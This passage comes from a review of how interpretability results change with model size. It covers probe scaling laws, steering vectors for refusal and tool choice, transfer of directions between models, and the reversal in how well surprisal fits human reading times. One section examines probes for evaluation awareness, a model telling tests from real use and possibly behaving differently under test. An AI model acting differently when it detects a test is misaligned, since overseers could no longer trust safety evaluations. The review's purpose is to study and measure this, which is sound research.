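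The map carries some information from the small model. When Shao and colleagues trained it on five tasks and applied it to the sixth, it averaged 0.44 on the 3B Llama model, compared with 0.25 for a random map. Shuffling the small model's scores removed most of the gain on five of the six tasks. On ARC-Easy, shuffled scores still gave 0.40, compared with 0.47 for the real ones, so much of that result came from what the map had learned about the large model in general. A fixed rule that matched layers by relative depth scored 0.25 on every task, which suggests that position alone is a poor guide to which parts correspond.

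Successful transfer is evidence that importance in one model helps predict importance in another, but it doesn't show that the two models use the same algorithm. The matrix can spread one head's score over hundreds of parts in the larger model, and the method ignores the connections between parts. A stronger test would check whether the predicted heads do the same jobs in the same order, as Tigges and colleagues did for the John and Mary task. Without such a check, the method is better suited to choosing which parts of a larger model to examine first.

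## Probes and steering vectors: choosing layer, strength and scale

Probes and steering vectors are simpler than circuits, but they still depend on choices such as which layer to use and how strongly to steer. A choice that suits one model size may not suit another.

### Training and scoring a probe

To train a probe, a researcher runs the model on labelled texts, such as harmful and harmless requests, saves the activations from one layer and fits a small classifier to them. The usual classifier is logistic regression, which gives an activation vector $h$ the score

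$$p = \sigma(w\cdot h + b),$$

where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function. Training adjusts the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ so that harmful texts score near 1 and harmless ones near 0. The language model itself doesn't change.

A text has one activation vector per token, so the researcher must also decide how to combine them. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) compared six ways of doing this on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Probes that used every token did best, and those that used only the last token consistently did poorly.

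Researchers usually report AUROC, the chance that a random positive case scores above a random negative one. If three harmful requests score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three harmless ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2, the harmful request scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.89.

A probe with a high AUROC can still miss many cases when its threshold is set to allow few false positives. McKenzie and colleagues' best probe had an average AUROC above 0.95 on their development data. But when the threshold let only 1% of harmless cases trigger the probe, it caught 43% of the high-stakes cases, while the best language-model monitor caught 55%.

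AUROC can't exceed 1, so gains look smaller as a probe improves. Suppose probes on models with 8, 27 and 70 billion parameters have AUROCs of 0.887, 0.913 and 0.916. Their errors, defined as 1 − AUROC, are 0.113, 0.087 and 0.084. Going from 8 to 27 billion parameters adds only 0.026 to the AUROC but removes 23% of the error. Trends can still be uneven when measured as error. Going from 27 to 70 billion removes only 3%, while a constant percentage reduction per doubling of model size would have lowered the error to about 0.071.

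### Choosing the layer for a probe

McKenzie and colleagues chose layer 31 of 80 by cross-validation, training on part of the labelled data, testing on the rest and rotating the parts. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, instead used the middle layer of every Pythia model. They also discarded an older plot because it used the layer with the highest test accuracy. Choosing a layer this way inflates scores, typically more in models with more layers to search.

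One study trained a probe to decode which of six tasks a prompt had assigned to a name. Its accuracy at the end of training was at or barely above the one-in-six baseline in the 160M and 410M models, but reached 65% to 71% in the 1B, 1.4B and 6.9B models. Using a fixed layer avoids the bias from choosing a layer by its test accuracy, but may miss the best layer in some models. Choosing a layer for each model on separate validation data avoids both problems but requires more labels.

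### Scaling laws for safety probes

In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, Wu and Wei (2026) tested whether probe error falls predictably as models get larger. They built six datasets of up to a million labelled examples, covering truth, sycophancy, policy violations, harmful requests, jailbreaks and prompt injection. Each example is paired with another that differs only in the words that decide the label. For instance, a true statement that Bruce Darnell served in the United States Army is paired with a false one that he served in the Marine Corps.

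They trained probes on 20 base models from five families. With a million labels, the error of a model with $N$ billion parameters closely followed

$$E(N) = A\,N^{-\alpha}.$$

For truth judgements in Qwen2.5, a probe that reads every layer and every token gave an $A$ of 0.15 and an $\alpha$ of 0.22, with a standard error of 0.02. The other families had different slopes. The exponents below, except Qwen2.5's, are calculated from Wu and Wei's rounded figures for each doubling of size.

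| Family | Models | Error multiplied by, per doubling | Exponent $\alpha$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 4, from 0.8B to 9B | 0.76 | 0.40 |
| Gemma 4 | 4, from about 2B to 31B | 0.79 | 0.34 |
| Qwen2.5 | 7, from 0.5B to 72B | 0.86 | 0.22 |
| OLMo 3 | 2, 7B and 32B | 0.89 | 0.17 |
| Ministral 3 | 3, from 3B to 14B | 0.93 | 0.10 |

Halving the error takes about 6 times as many parameters in Qwen3.5, about 24 times as many in Qwen2.5 and several hundred times as many in Ministral 3. The evidence for a power law is strongest in Qwen2.5, which has seven sizes. The law can't be tested on OLMo 3, which has only two sizes, because a straight line fits any two points.

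The number of labels also matters. Wu and Wei extended the formula to $D$ labels:

$$E(N,D) = E(N) + \big(0.5 - E(N)\big)\,\frac{B}{B + D\sqrt{N}}.$$

With no labels, the error is 0.5, or guessing. As labels accumulate, it falls towards $E(N)$, and it falls sooner in larger models. For Qwen2.5, $B$ is 3,400. The formula gives these AUROCs:

| Labels | 0.5B | 7B | 72B | Gap, 0.5B to 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
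| 100 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.08 |
| 1,000 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.82 | 0.26 |
| 10,000 | 0.72 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.20 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.12 |

The apparent effect of size is therefore more than three times as large with 1,000 labels as with 100, and about 1.5 times as large with a million as with 1,000. These figures are approximate, because the formula's predictions typically differed from the measured errors by about 0.03, and by 0.115 at worst. But a study that trains probes on a few hundred examples partly measures how quickly each model's probe learns, not just how well it could eventually do.

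The best kind of probe also depends on the number of labels. On Qwen2.5-32B, a simple probe of the last token did better with fewer than about 9,100 labels, and the probe that reads everything did better with more. Wu and Wei had used results from smaller models to predict that this crossover would occur at 9,300 labels. In a wider test, laws fitted to at least three smaller models predicted the next model's error to within 0.02 in 72% of cases, compared with 54% for a straight line through the last two sizes.

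Even when probe error falls reliably with model size, the trend can have several causes. A probe can't detect that a statement is false if the model never learned the relevant fact, so error on the truth task falls partly because larger models have learned more facts. Larger models also have wider activations, which give the probe more weights to adjust. Projecting every model's activations to the same width would show how much the extra weights matter.

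### Do larger models recognise tests better?

Studies disagree about how model size affects evaluation awareness, which is how well a model distinguishes a test from real use. Safety tests are less informative if a model can recognise them and behave differently. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Su and colleagues, 2025) reports that probes find stronger signs of this awareness in larger models, and that their strength follows a power law. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (Manek, 2026) found no such law within model families.

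The two studies used almost the same method. For each layer, they computed a direction from 203 synthetic contrasting pairs about testing and deployment, subtracting the average activation for one side of the pairs from the average for the other. They then measured how far activations pointed in that direction on 400 prompts from the Situational Awareness Dataset, a public benchmark, and reported the best layer.

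| | Chaudhary and colleagues | Manek |
|---|---|---|
| Families in the main analysis | Gemma 3, Phi-3, GPT-OSS, Llama 3.1 | Qwen2.5, Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 |
| Most sizes in one family | 5 | 6 |
| Largest model | 70B | 32B |
| Score | AUROC's distance from 0.5 | Highest AUROC |
| Reported trend | Rises with size | Irregular in Qwen2.5, falls in Gemma 2 |

Chaudhary and colleagues report 15 models, but their text names only ten outside the excluded Qwen family. Gemma 3 is the only one of the four families with more than two sizes, so the trend depends heavily on comparisons between families. The paper gives no exponent for the power law, which couldn't continue indefinitely because the distance from 0.5 can't exceed 0.5.

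They left out Qwen because its results looked anomalous and other researchers had reported that its training data included benchmark questions. Their appendix shows that awareness in Qwen2.5 didn't rise with size, which Manek also found. In both studies, the best layer for Qwen2.5-32B was layer 2. The studies therefore agree on the only family they both tested, and much of the dispute is about whether to include it.

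Manek looked for signs that the models had memorized this benchmark. Given the first 60% of a question, no model came close to reproducing the rest, and Qwen did no better than the other families. The benchmark's text was also less predictable than comparison text for all the models, though that could simply mean the text is harder. The contamination evidence that earlier work cited against Qwen came from maths benchmarks. Excluding a family partly because it breaks the trend also makes the trend look more general than it is.

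Manek's own results for the two families with at least three sizes are:

| Model | Highest AUROC | Depth of best layer (0 = first, 1 = last) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 0.711 | 0.33 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.791 | 0.96 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.792 | 0.97 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.690 | 0.56 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.754 | 0.02 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.730 | 0.03 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.756 | 0.89 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.660 | 0.98 |
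| Gemma 2 27B | 0.586 | 0.30 |

With 200 prompts of each kind, an AUROC near 0.75 has a standard error of about 0.024. The fall in Gemma 2 is too large to be noise from the choice of prompts, and the dip at Qwen2.5 7B probably is too. The difference between the 14B and 32B models is small enough to be noise.

The result at a depth of 0.02 in Qwen2.5 14B seems to reflect which tokens the prompts contain. Manek suggests instead that larger models may represent the distinction more abstractly and make it available earlier. But Manek numbers layers from 1 and reads activations before each layer's attention step, so in this 48-layer model a depth of 0.02 means layer 1, where the activations are still just the embeddings of individual tokens. No information has yet moved between tokens, so a prompt's average score can depend only on which tokens it contains. The direction came from the embeddings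 of answer tokens such as "A" and "B", which carry no information about testing.

If that numbering is right, the probe at this layer detected a difference in vocabulary between the two sets of prompts. Even if the numbering is off by one layer, the model had done very little processing by that point. A classifier that only counts words would be a suitable baseline, and only a probe that outperformed it would suggest that the model recognises tests.

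The scores also treat reversed rankings differently. If a layer's AUROC is 0.2, the probe separates the prompts fairly well but in the wrong order. Chaudhary and colleagues would score that layer 0.3, the same as one with an AUROC of 0.8, while Manek, who takes the maximum, would ignore it. The choice of score could therefore change both the trend and which layer looks best. Manek notes that the sign is hard to interpret, because the direction comes from answer tokens but the test averages over the whole prompt.

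Formatting may also cause differences between model families. Chaudhary and colleagues found much higher scores on GPT-OSS-20B with the standard chat template than with two alternatives.

Because all these models have public weights, one study could settle much of the dispute by testing both sets with the same code. It would need to choose layers on separate prompts, take activations from the same token positions in training and testing, compare the results with a word-count baseline and estimate a separate trend for each family. It should also use more than one benchmark. A rise above the baseline in most families would support Chaudhary and colleagues' conclusion, though not necessarily a power law.

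A good probe score doesn't show that a model uses the information. Llama 3.2 1B had the highest probe AUROC in Manek's study, 0.873. But when it was asked directly whether a prompt came from a test, only 60% of its answers were readable, and just 51% of those were correct.

### Making and applying a steering vector

A probe only reads activations, while a steering vector changes them. The most common recipe starts with contrasting texts, such as one in which the assistant refuses a request and one in which it complies. The steering vector is the difference between the average activations at one layer:

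$$v = \bar h_{\text{refuse}} - \bar h_{\text{comply}}.$$

While the model generates text, the researcher replaces the activation $h$ at that layer with

$$h + \lambda v,$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength. A positive value pushes towards refusal and a negative one away from it. Some researchers add the vector at every token position and others only at the last, and some steer one layer while others steer all of them.

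Steering may have no effect at the layer where a probe reads a property best. Billa's logistic probe was more than 93% accurate at every layer of Gemma 2 2B, but steering had no effect at early layers. Steering worked at layers where the model's own output step could already extract the answer, usually near the end. For refusal in Llama 2, however, Ali and colleagues found that steering worked best about 40% of the way through the model. Using the same relative depth for every model and task could therefore make a model seem unsteerable when the layer was just a poor choice.

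### Four conflicting results

The results of Ali and colleagues conflict with Billa's, and two other studies add to the disagreement. In *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation*, Deshpande, Giyahchi and colleagues (2026) steered two OLMo 2 models towards four kinds of bad output, including toxicity and sycophancy. In *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) steered models to call a different software tool from the one a user's request needed.

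| Study | Sizes | Outcome | Trend with size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ali and colleagues | Llama 2: 7B, 13B, 70B | Choosing to refuse, in multiple-choice questions | Weaker |
| Billa | Pythia: 160M to 6.9B | Probability of one next word | Stronger overall |
| Deshpande and colleagues | OLMo 2: 7B, 32B | Combined success, coherence and diversity | Usually worse |
| Wu and colleagues | Gemma 3: 1B to 27B; Qwen3: 0.6B to 14B; others | Writing the chosen tool's name | Better, then level |

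None of these trends is as clear as its summary. Ali and colleagues fitted a curve to the peak effect:

$$y = 0.081 + 2.4\,e^{-0.42x},$$

where $x$ is billions of parameters. The curve gives 0.21 at 7B, 0.09 at 13B and 0.08 at 70B, so almost all the decline is between the two smallest models. It also has three constants for three data points, so a close fit says little about the true shape.

In Billa's Pythia results, the average effect was 0.011 at 160M, then 0.038, 0.022, 0.030 and 0.037 as size increased. The four larger models show no clear trend. Billa calls a concept steerable if the output step gave the right answer more than 10% of the time at some middle layer. The number of steerable concepts rises from 5 to 9 out of 23, but this doesn't measure how many interventions succeeded.

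Deshpande and colleagues compared the 7B and 32B OLMo models in 16 combinations of concept and steering method. The 7B model was significantly better in eight and the 32B model in two. They also report a negative correlation with size in 14 of the 16, but with two sizes this means only that the 7B model had the higher average.

On a list of 15 tools, Wu and colleagues found that steering succeeded for 56% to 78% of tool pairs in models with at least 4 billion parameters:

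| Family | Success by size (%) |
|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 1B: 31; 4B: 56; 12B: 73; 27B: 78 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B: 45; 1.7B: 69; 4B: 71; 8B: 77; 14B: 78 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8B: 60 |

The data don't support a general threshold at 4 billion parameters, because Qwen3 1.7B did better than both Gemma 3 4B and Llama 3.1 8B. The levelling off near 78% is a ceiling effect. Four of the tools have names beginning with "get", and steering at the last layer can change only the first token of the name, so it couldn't switch a call from one "get" tool to another. This limited success to 165 of the 210 pairs, or 79%.

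The trend also depends on the tools. On a set of real airline tools, steering succeeded in 60% of trials with Gemma 3 1B and 47% with the 27B version. Each model had only 30 trials, so the difference could easily be noise.

### When the same strength isn't the same push

One explanation for these conflicts is that a given strength can be a large push in one model and a small one in another. Suppose a researcher adds a vector of length 10, at right angles to the existing activation, in two models:

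| | Model P | Model Q |
|---|---|---|
| Typical length of an activation | 20 | 200 |
| Length of the added vector | 10 | 10 |
| Added vector as a share of the activation | 50% | 5% |
| Change in the activation's direction | 27° | 3° |

Each later layer rescales the residual stream before using it, so the change in direction matters more than the absolute length. If a 20° turn is enough to change the behaviour of both models, steering works in P and fails in Q. A researcher who tested only this strength might conclude that Q is harder to steer, even though a vector of length 100 would have turned Q's activation by 27°, the same angle as in P.

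Expressing strength relative to the activation's typical length removes this problem, but some differences between models remain. Armstrong and colleagues used this scale to steer refusal, testing strengths of 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.8 and 1.2 times the typical length. The table shows the lowest strength at which each model refused at least half of a set of harmless requests.

| Family | Small | Medium | Large |
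|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 2B: 0.4 | 9B: 0.4 | 27B: 0.1 |
| Llama 3 | 1B: 0.4 | 8B: 0.8 | 70B: 0.8 |
| Qwen2.5 | 1.5B: 0.2 | 7B: 0.4 | 72B: 0.8 |

Larger models needed a higher relative steering strength in Llama and Qwen but a lower one in Gemma. A fixed strength of 0.4 would have been too weak for the two larger Llama models and four times what Gemma 2 27B needed. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, since Qwen2.5 72B was steered at a later layer than the rest, but it suggests that the trend with size depends on the model family even after scaling the strength.

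Poorly matched strength could also explain much of the OLMo result. Deshpande and colleagues used the same ten strengths for both models and added the vector at every layer. The 32B model has 64 layers and the 7B model has 32, so they added the vector twice as many times in the larger model. Steering too strongly makes text less coherent and less varied, which would also lower the combined score. One of their four methods also fixed every vector's length at 1, regardless of any difference in the size of the activations.

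To test this explanation, researchers could steer one layer in each model, using strengths that range from too weak to have any effect to strong enough to make the text incoherent. Comparing each model's best result would then be fairer than comparing averages over a shared range.

Ravulapalli and Chadha steered two Pythia models on the task of recalling what a prompt had assigned to a name, using a vector scaled to half the activation's length. Steering towards the correct answer repaired 89% of the 1.4B model's mistakes and 87% of the 6.9B model's. When the probe chose the answer to steer towards, the figures were 64% and 55%. A random direction repaired 8% in both. Because the models responded almost equally to steering towards the correct answer, the larger gap with the probe may come from its choice of answer. However, the steered layers weren't matched between the models, and two sizes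 can't establish a trend.

### Outcome measures, floors and missing sizes

A change in probability depends on where the probability started. Suppose steering raises the log-odds of an answer by 1 in three models:

| Probability before | Probability after | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.23 |
| 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.03 |

The push is the same each time, but the middle model looks about ten times as steerable as the others. This problem particularly affects refusal, because chat models already refuse most harmful requests. In Ali and colleagues' study, steering away from refusal had a larger effect than steering towards it at all three sizes, as expected if refusal had little room to increase. Reporting the change in log-odds, along with the unsteered probability, would make models easier to compare.

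Steering a weak model towards a word can't reveal much if the model doesn't know the concept, which probably explains part of the low average in Pythia-160M. Comparing models only on concepts they all handle without steering would separate a lack of knowledge from resistance to steering, but it would leave fewer concepts, and probably easier ones.

Even when steering strength is matched, the trend across model sizes can depend on which outcome is measured. Changing one tool's name is a narrower task than producing 256 tokens of coherent sycophancy, and a larger model might be easier to steer on the first and harder on the second. No study has measured both in the same models, and two of the four studies cover only two or three sizes.

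Given these problems, there is no good evidence for a general law relating steering to model size. The best-supported pattern is that very small models are harder to steer on some tasks, as the tool study found in two model families. There is less support for the claim that steering keeps getting weaker as models grow, because the Llama 2 decline comes mostly from one step up in size and the OLMo comparison probably confounds size with steering strength.

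### Carrying a direction from one model to another

Armstrong and colleagues' transfer experiments avoid some of these problems by comparing each borrowed direction with the receiving model's own, at the same layer and strength. To carry a direction, they run both models on the same prompts and fit a linear map from the first model's activations, $x$, to the second's, $y$:

$$y \approx xW + b.$$

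Multiplying a direction from the first model by $W$ gives a direction of the right width for the second. They measure success as recovery:

$$R = \frac{E_{\text{carried}} - E_0}{E_{\text{own}} - E_0},$$

where $E$ is the outcome with each direction and $E_0$ the outcome with none. If steering raises refusal from 0% to 60% with the model's own direction and to 57% with the carried one, recovery is 95%.

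The table shows average recovery when the map is trained on different prompts. It covers the refusal direction and a direction that picks the correct answer on two benchmarks, TruthfulQA and ARC. Negative values mean that the model did worse with the direction than without it.

| Direction and map | Refusal (%) | TruthfulQA (%) | ARC (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random direction, no map | 1 | −6 | −150 |
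| Map trained on maths questions only | 2 | 15 | −66 |
| Map trained on varied ordinary questions | 54 | 77 | 16 |
| Same, plus prompts of the kind the tool works on | 102 | 98 | 88 |

A linear map can only learn how two models correspond along directions in which its training data varies. Armstrong and colleagues calculate a coverage score from 0 to 1 for how much of a direction the training prompts span. Refusal directions recovered 99% of the effect on average when coverage was at least 0.95, and 4% when it was below 0.8.

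This helps explain why some earlier attempts failed. A 2026 study by Syed found that directions transferred between model families often changed behaviour no more than random ones, and another by Agarwal found that transfer got worse in models below about 1.7 billion parameters. In Armstrong and colleagues' study, the two smallest receiving models (1 and 1.5 billion parameters) recovered 97% and 102% when the map included suitable prompts.

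The successful transfer of the refusal direction is evidence that models of very different sizes have corresponding directions for refusal, but transferring it saves little work. In the same test, a transferred direction recovered 103%, and one built inside the receiving model from the same 32 prompts recovered 97%. Transfer helps more with the answer-picking direction. On ARC, the transferred direction recovered 88% without any labels from the receiving model, while one built inside that model from the same unlabelled prompts did worse than no direction at all.

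Recovery is a ratio to the receiving model's own result, so high recovery doesn't mean that the models are equally steerable. The team also left out models whose own direction had too little effect. Mistral 7B, for example, refused only 9% of harmful requests before steering, so it never served as a receiver for refusal. The two largest models ran with their weights compressed to four bits. The team used the answer-picking and sentiment directions only to read activations. For the refusal test, the team used a steering strength they had found with the receiving model's own direction, so someone with only the carried direction would still need to find the right strength for the new model.

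## Telling a real difference between sizes from a measurement fault

The disagreements over steering and evaluation awareness come from a handful of recent studies, too few to settle them. Researchers have spent longer studying a reversal in how well language models predict human reading times, and have tested several explanations for it.

### How the trend reversed

The surprisal of a word is the negative logarithm of the probability a model gives it in context:

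$$s(w_t) = -\log_2 p(w_t \mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1}).$$

A word with a probability of 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, and one with a probability of 1/1,024 has a surprisal of 10 bits. If a model splits a word into several tokens, researchers add up the tokens' surprisals. People generally take longer to read words with higher surprisal.

To measure how well a model's surprisal fits reading times, researchers run two regressions. One predicts the time spent on each word from simple properties such as its length and its position in the sentence. The other also uses surprisal. The log-likelihood (LL) of a regression shows how probable it makes the observed times, so the fit is

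$$\Delta LL = LL_{\text{with surprisal}} - LL_{\text{without}}.$$

A higher value means that surprisal helps more. The value also grows with the number of observations, so it can be used to compare models on the same dataset but not results across datasets.

In an early study, *On the Predictive Power of Neural Language Models*, Wilcox, Gauthier and colleagues (2020) trained more than two dozen models on up to 42 million tokens. Models with lower perplexity (2 to the power of average surprisal) generally fit reading times better.

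Larger transformers showed the opposite. In *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit*, Oh and Schuler (2022) tested 17 models: four sizes of GPT-2 (124 million to 1.6 billion parameters), five from the GPT-Neo family (125 million to 20 billion) and eight of OPT (125 million to 66 billion). The reading data came from Natural Stories, in which 181 people read ten stories one word at a time at their own pace, and Dundee, which recorded the eye movements of ten people reading 67 newspaper editorials.

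In every family and on both datasets, the smallest model fit best and each larger one fit worse. The slope was statistically significant in five of the six comparisons. The exception was GPT-2, the family with the fewest sizes, on Natural Stories (*p* = 0.07).

Oh and Schuler (2023), in *Transformer-Based Language Model Surprisal Predicts Human Reading Times Best*, used Pythia's checkpoints to find when in training surprisal's fit to human reading times stops improving. Most of the eight models fit best after 1,000 steps, or about 2 billion training tokens, and at that point fit had no systematic relation to model size. By the end of training, each larger model fit worse than the next smaller one. The exact turning point is uncertain because the neighbouring checkpoints are at about 1 and 4 billion tokens.

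They also trained eight models no larger than Pythia-70M. After 10,000 steps, a model with two layers and a width of 192 fit best, and smaller models fit worse. The earlier and later studies therefore seem to describe two parts of the same curve, where fit improves as prediction improves, up to a point, and then declines. Models of different sizes fell on the same curve of fit against perplexity, so size appears to matter mainly because it improves prediction, much as ability explained many of the differences in chain-of-thought faithfulness.

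### Leaked texts and overconfidence

Many texts used in reading studies are online, so models may have memorized them. Oh, Zhu and Schuler (2025), in *The Inverse Scaling Effect of Pre-Trained Language Model Surprisal*, searched two training datasets for the longest run of tokens shared with each passage in five reading datasets. They found complete passages from only one reading dataset, Provo, and most of those passages occurred fewer than ten times.

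They then trained models with 28, 70 and 162 million parameters on 21 billion tokens of text that shared no more than 11 consecutive tokens with any passage. Larger models still fit worse on all five datasets. One run at each of three sizes is a reasonable test of whether a known trend disappears, though it would be weak evidence for a new one. When the researchers deliberately trained the models on the reading texts, fit fell more in the larger ones. Heavy leakage would therefore exaggerate the reversal, but the reversal also occurs without heavy leakage.

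Another suggestion was that large models are overconfident. Liu, Škrjanec and Demberg (2023), in *Temperature-scaling surprisal estimates improve fit to human reading times*, tested two versions of this idea on GPT-2. One version, that large models are overconfident about the text itself, fails because calibration generally improved with size.

The other version is that large models are more certain than human readers. To test it, Liu and colleagues flattened each model's probabilities with a temperature $T$:

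$$p_T(w) = \frac{p(w)^{1/T}}{\sum_v p(v)^{1/T}}.$$

If a word has a probability of 0.8 and four alternatives have 0.05 each, a temperature of 2.5 lowers the word's probability to 0.43 and raises its surprisal from 0.3 to 1.2 bits. Temperatures of about 2.5 improved the fit of every model on all three datasets. On Natural Stories, the improvement rose from 60% for the smallest GPT-2 to 89% for the largest. This narrowed the gap between sizes, but smaller models still fit better.

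Excess certainty therefore explains at most part of the gap. Most of the gain from flattening came from words that the models split into several tokens, so flattening may compensate for how the models handle those words rather than reproduce readers' uncertainty.

### Rare words and word statistics

Oh and Schuler's 2022 study also examined which words produced the reversal. Regressions based on larger models underestimated the time people spend on nouns and adjectives, especially names. After "Elvis", for example, a language model easily predicts "Presley", but people still take time to process a name. Larger models' surprisals are also smaller overall, so the regression gives those surprisals more weight and overestimates the time people spend on words such as conjunctions.

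In *Frequency Explains the Inverse Correlation of Large Language Models' Size*, Oh, Yue and Schuler (2024) extended this to four model families and four English datasets. They sorted the words into fifths by frequency, and the reversal was strongest in the rarest fifth on every dataset.

The timing during training fits too. In Pythia, surprisal showed no strong trend with model size during the first 1,000 steps. From step 2,000 on, larger models had lower surprisal, especially on rare words, and their errors in predicting reading times on those words grew faster than those of smaller models. When the researchers cut the context to the last 49, 24 or 9 tokens, surprisal on rare words rose more in larger models, which suggests that these models rely more on distant context.

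Michaelov and Levy (2026), in *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best*, propose that reading times mainly follow simple word statistics. A bigram probability depends only on the previous word, and a trigram probability on the previous two. For each checkpoint in three model families, they calculated how closely its surprisal correlated with reading times and with these statistics. The two sets of correlations rose and fell together. On the Provo corpus, the agreement was 0.993 between Pythia's correlations with bigrams and its correlations with the time readers first spent on each word.

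That number is weaker evidence than it seems, because both correlations rise early in training and fall later, and anything else that peaks around step 1,000 would also match them. Michaelov and Levy's results from raw word counts are better evidence, since they don't depend on a model's training. Single-word and bigram statistics correlated with reading times better than longer sequences did, and counting them in trillions of tokens instead of billions did not weaken the correlation. But the best language models still correlated slightly better than the raw counts, so these statistics can't be the whole explanation.

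### Reading an earlier layer

All these studies took surprisal from a model's final layer. In *Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally*, Kuribayashi, Oseki and colleagues (2025) applied the output step to every layer of 21 models and compared the resulting surprisal with 15 sets of human data. On Natural Stories, layers in the first fifth of the models fit reading times about three times as well as those in the last fifth. With each model's best layer, larger models generally fit at least as well as smaller ones.

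Taking the best layer favours deeper models, because the deepest had 64 layers to choose from and the shallowest had six. But in the larger GPT-2 and OPT models, between 73% and 94% of layers beat the best final-layer result in their family, so the improvement doesn't depend on one layer scoring well by chance. The evidence from Pythia is weaker, since the share of such layers ranges from 0% to 85%.

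The reversal also persisted on one version of Natural Stories, in which people chose which of two words came next, and in several of 13 languages. The 2026 paper *Reader Proficiency Shapes Layer-wise Surprisal Profiles* describes later work in which early layers did better on ordinary text and late layers did better on difficult sentence structures.

These results are consistent with the accounts based on rare words and word statistics. Kuribayashi and colleagues found that surprisal from early layers is closer to bigram surprisal, and that the gains over the final layer were largest on long and infrequent words. But the results do challenge the conclusion that nothing in a larger model resembles human reading.

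### Brain scans and Chinese readers

If the reversal came from something peculiar to reading times, it should disappear with another human measure. Lin and Schuler (2025), in *Surprisal from Larger Transformer-based Language Models Predicts fMRI Data More Poorly*, used the same 17 models to predict brain activity. One dataset came from 78 people listening to the Natural Stories texts, and the other from people reading short passages. Larger models fit both datasets worse, though the trend was less regular than for reading times. When Lin and Schuler averaged the responses across people, the trend remained significant for the stories but not for the passages.

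Other researchers had found that larger models predict brain activity better, but they used the models' activations instead of surprisal. Kuribayashi and colleagues point out that activation width differs between models, which confounds such comparisons. Surprisal avoids this confound because it is a single number per word at every model size.

The strongest challenge to a general rule comes from results on Chinese text. In *A Systematic Analysis of the Predictive Power of LM Surprisal*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained five sizes of a Pythia-like model on 30 billion tokens of Chinese and tested them on eye-tracking data from a detective novel, news reports and encyclopedia-style passages. The table shows the average fit ($\Delta LL$) over the later part of training. First-pass time is the time spent on a word before the eyes first leave it, and total time also includes any return to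 it.

| Text | Measure | 14M | 70M | 160M | 410M | 1.4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novel | Total | 1,216 | 2,219 | 2,506 | 2,610 | 2,642 |
| | First pass | 990 | 1,086 | 1,206 | 1,249 | 1,322 |
| News | Total | 365 | 488 | 508 | 396 | 396 |
| | First pass | 221 | 237 | 227 | 179 | 170 |
| Encyclopedia | Total | 100 | 103 | 100 | 68 | 28 |
| | First pass | 99 | 82 | 81 | 54 | 28 |

The trend differs between texts, even though the models are the same. As model size increases, the fit improves on the novel, worsens on the encyclopedia passages, and improves then worsens on the news reports.

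Genre can't be the whole reason. English readers of the same novel, Agatha Christie's *The Mysterious Affair at Styles*, produced one of the five datasets in the leakage study, and larger models fit that dataset worse. Those models had at most 162 million parameters and trained on only 21 billion tokens, so a difference in model size or amount of training is also an unlikely explanation.

Another possibility is that fit declines only once a model predicts a text too well, and that the models had not reached this turning point on the novel. The novel was the hardest text for a separate Chinese model to predict, with a perplexity of 61, compared with 47 for the news reports and 32 for the encyclopedia passages. Three datasets would fall in the predicted order by chance one time in six, so this explanation needs to be tested on more texts.

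The Chinese results also show a limit of the word-statistics account. Late in training, the correlation between the largest model's surprisal and trigram statistics fell by 0.19 on both the novel and the news reports. Yet the model's fit to total reading time fell by only 3% from its peak on the novel, compared with 24% on the news reports. The trigram statistics came from Wikipedia, which may be a poor match for the novel, but moving away from them evidently doesn't always reduce fit much.

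### Which explanations survive

Leakage and poor calibration don't explain the reversal, and it isn't limited to reading times. The rare-word explanation has the best support in English, because it identifies which words produce the reversal and when in training it appears. The word-statistics account may describe much of the same effect, since a rare word is also improbable after most other words.

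The reversal is therefore a real difference between the final predictions of small and large models on most of the English data. *The Depth of a Prediction* (November 2026) still cites it as an established finding within model families. But larger models don't fit human reading worse in every language, on every text or at every layer, and nobody has explained why the Chinese novel is an exception.

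### How many sizes a trend needs

Several studies in this field report a trend from three model sizes. If the scores were pure noise, every order of $n$ sizes would be equally likely. There are $n!$ possible orders, and two of them are monotonic, one rising steadily and one falling steadily, so the chance of a monotonic result is

$$\frac{2}{n!}.$$

| Number of sizes | Chance of a steady rise or fall from noise |
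|---|---|
| 3 | 1 in 3 |
| 4 | 1 in 12 |
| 5 | 1 in 60 |
| 8 | 1 in 20,160 |

The chance that noise alone produces a steady trend across model sizes halves if the researcher predicted the trend's direction beforehand. The chance of finding at least one such trend rises if the researcher tries several metrics. With ten unrelated metrics and three sizes, noise alone would produce about three steady trends on average.

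By this standard, the decline in steering across three Llama 2 models is weak evidence unless the differences clearly exceed the noise between training seeds. The decline in reading-time fit across eight OPT models is much stronger evidence, because noise would almost never produce it.

Measuring only three sizes can also hide the shape of a real trend. For total reading time on the Chinese news reports, the apparent trend depends on which three of the same five models are compared. The values rise across the 14M, 70M and 160M models (365, 488, 508), peak at the middle size across the 14M, 160M and 1.4B models (365, 508, 396), and fall then level off across the 70M, 410M and 1.4B models (488, 396, 396).

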